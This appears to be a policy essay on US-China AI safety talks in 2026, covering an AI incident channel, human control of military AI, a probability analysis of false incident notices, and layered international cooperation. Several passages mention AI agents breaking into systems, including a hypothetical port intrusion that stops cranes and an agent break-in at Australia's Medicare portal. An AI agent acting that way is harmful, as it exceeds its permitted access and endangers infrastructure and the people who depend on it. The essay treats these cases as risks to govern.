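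After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, both governments confirmed in writing that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold the next round of the dialogue in November. A White House fact sheet called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used the usual term. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) said it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what the two sides would tell each other.

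Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said on television that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the rule from the same interview. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. A drone that chose its own targets during an operation a general had approved would break the first version but could comply with the second.

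VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that Trump and Xi's understanding to keep humans in charge of military AI was not in any written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the rule will work.

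Trump also told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to implement some "joint guardrails", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), an *Epoch Times* article reposted by another site. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but VOA quotes him speaking against "any form of globalist regulation" at the same summit. Without a text, people outside the talks can't tell what the guardrails are.

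| Talks | In writing | Known only from officials' remarks | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint agreement | Most of what the two sides discussed | That the meeting took place |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | How each country applies this | The wording, but not the secret command systems |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No formal AI dialogue | That the leaders discussed one | Almost nothing |
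| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | What the channel is for in practice | Whether the governments name contact points and hold the meetings |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | On the Chinese side, a general call for human control of AI | Human involvement in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | Nothing until there is a more precise rule |

It is unclear whether the next round of the AI dialogue took place in November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report, gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the meeting as due that month and suggested that it next address what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed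 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The G20 summit in Florida does not begin until 14 December 2026, so it has not added anything yet. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump expects Xi to attend. The main themes are energy security, new technologies and cutting regulation, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026).

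Talks between the two militaries may be just as important. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on preventing crises, but that it was still unfinished in November because American officials disagreed about it. Officials from both countries nevertheless met in Washington early that month to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai two weeks later to discuss unsafe encounters.

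### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's AI agents get into a Chinese port's computer system during a badly supervised test, and the cranes stop. Chinese officials can tell that the attack came from the United States, but not whether anyone ordered it. A working channel would need four things.

1. **A trigger.** The two governments would agree beforehand which events require a message. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model. It required an immediate warning about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The word "unexplained" is useful because it tells officials not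 to wait until they know the cause.
2. **A contact point.** Each government would name an office that has staff day and night, can reach the country's AI developers and has permission to send a message without waiting for a minister. The offices would test the connection regularly, as Washington and Moscow did with their hotline.
3. **A notice.** The American office would give the time of the break-in, the systems affected, the internet addresses the agents had used and whether they were still running. It would state that nobody had ordered the attack. It would not have to explain how the model works.
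4. **A reply.** The Chinese office would confirm that it had received the message, perhaps within half an hour, and report whether the attack had stopped. It could ask questions or request that the company shut down its agents. A fuller explanation could follow days later.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, calls for agreement on which incidents governments must report, how quickly, what information they share and what happens if one of them fails to do so. It also reports that the September talks were too short to settle specific questions.

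### Why a false notice is a problem, and silence is a bigger one

An attacker could also use the channel, by claiming that a deliberate attack was an accident. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 percent chance that the port attack is deliberate. They believe that the United States would send a notice in 80 percent of real accidents, and would send a false one in 50 percent of deliberate attacks. The numbers are invented. Once they receive a notice, the chance that the attack is deliberate is

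(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.71, or about 21 percent

That is only a little reassuring. But an attacker would rarely send a notice that arrives before the port has detected anything and helps it lock the agents out. If the chance of such a notice after a deliberate attack is only 5 percent, the result falls to about 3 percent. A notice is therefore more reassuring when it comes early and helps the victim.

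If no notice arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack in the original example rises from 30 to 52 percent:

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.15 / 0.29

Once a channel between governments exists, silence looks suspicious, even though the American government might be silent only because the company has not told it about an incident or, like OpenAI after the Medicare break-in, does not yet know what its agents have done. The channel could therefore increase the danger unless developers monitor their agents and report incidents to their own governments within hours. Lim and Kok quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who supports the channel but doubts that the two countries will use it effectively. They also point out that the plan has no role for private companies.

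The channel may also fail because nobody answers. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two sides had the means to talk, but Chinese leaders had political reasons not to answer. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Regular calls about minor incidents would make it easier to answer a call about a serious one.

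Governments can also suspend the incident channel. China cancelled several military talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In 2024 it stopped arms control talks over American arms sales to the island. The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it too. The two governments should agree to keep the incident channel open even when other talks stop.

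In some incidents, no government is clearly responsible for sending a warning. If criminals in a third country use a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government may know nothing about it. The channel would then be useful for asking questions, but China would have had no duty to send a warning.

### Three layers of cooperation

Governments could choose partners separately for each safety task instead of using one group for all of them. They could assess each task against the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe, and share it as widely as those risks allow.

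| | Who takes part | What they work on | What they keep back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for everyone | Every state | Warning the victims of an incident, a common definition of an incident, and testing for severe misuse before release | Security details that would help attackers |
| Technical exchange | States with advanced developers or capable testing institutes, including the US and China | Verification, report formats and the reliability of tests | Prompting techniques and dangerous test questions |
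| Sensitive work | Allies with rules for protecting secrets | Tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the security of model weights | Whatever a partner does not need to know |

The rules that apply to every country should be few and short. Most countries have no frontier developer, but an incident could harm any of them, so they all need to know whom to call. A UN body or ISO and IEC could publish the definitions. Some common ground already exists. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in an interim scientific report on AI safety in 2024, and 17 Chinese companies have signed voluntary safety commitments organised by a government think tank.

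Governments should set a standard of competence for the technical exchange and admit any institute that meets it. The exchange could begin with an AI version of the Joint Verification Experiment. It should also include Bessent's proposal to exchange testing practices with China, though the American team would have to withhold its prompting techniques.

The allied group would run the most sensitive tests and should share its main conclusions. Suppose its institutes find that a new open-weight model from a Chinese company gives real help with making a virus. They would keep their questions and the model's answers secret, but tell the Chinese government and the company which model is dangerous and what kind of help it gives. Chinese testers could then test the model with their own questions. If they reached the same result, the company could withdraw the official download, although copies would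 remain. It would be much better for the institutes to get the model before its release, and a developer is more likely to allow that if its own government runs the first test.

Officials can also move work from one layer to another. For example, they might first work with allies on a method for checking computing use, bring it to the technical exchange once they know what it reveals, and make it part of a rule for everyone when it is cheap and reliable.

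### Objections to the layered approach

Hawks will object that such talks help the weaker side most. Chinese negotiators may learn what American officials worry about, and China could take part while its companies continue distillation and other practices that American developers want to stop. That risk is small for an incident form and larger for the technical exchange. Governments would need someone with the power to stop a project that drifts into a more sensitive subject. China, for its part, worries that Washington will use safety as a pretext for containment.

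Vague agreements also let leaders point to a dialogue as proof that they are dealing with the danger while their companies keep racing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right, small agreements are the only ones available, but the two governments should at least make them specific enough for someone to notice when a country breaks them. A rule that humans should be involved is too vague for that, and even a rule that a named officer must approve each strike would be hard for foreign observers to check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Officials could write those scenarios together before they try to agree on a rule.

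Safety measures can also make people take more risks. A government that trusts the locks on its nuclear weapons may send the weapons to more bases, and one that trusts its monitoring of AI agents may let them run more of its power grid. This is a reason to keep checking how people use a safety measure, but few would consider it a reason to remove the locks from nuclear weapons.

Other countries have the strongest objection to a deal between the United States and China, because it would leave out almost everyone who has to live with the results. If an American AI agent broke into a Brazilian hospital, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not help Brazil, and the two powers might prefer to keep the incident quiet. They could also write rules that suit their own companies and present them to everyone else as settled.

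Two nuclear treaties show a better and a worse way to bring other countries into an agreement between rivals. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They immediately opened it to every country on the same terms, and more than 100 had signed by the end of the year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has one set of rules for the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967 and another for everyone else. It has probably helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries without them still complain that the five have not kept their promise to work towards disarmament.

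An AI incident agreement could follow the example of the test ban. The United States and China could set up the first connection between their offices, publish the form they use and let any other country join on the same terms. They could also promise from the start to warn any country affected by an incident. Such a promise would have given Australia a claim to a prompt warning about its Medicare portal, even though it had no part in the negotiations.
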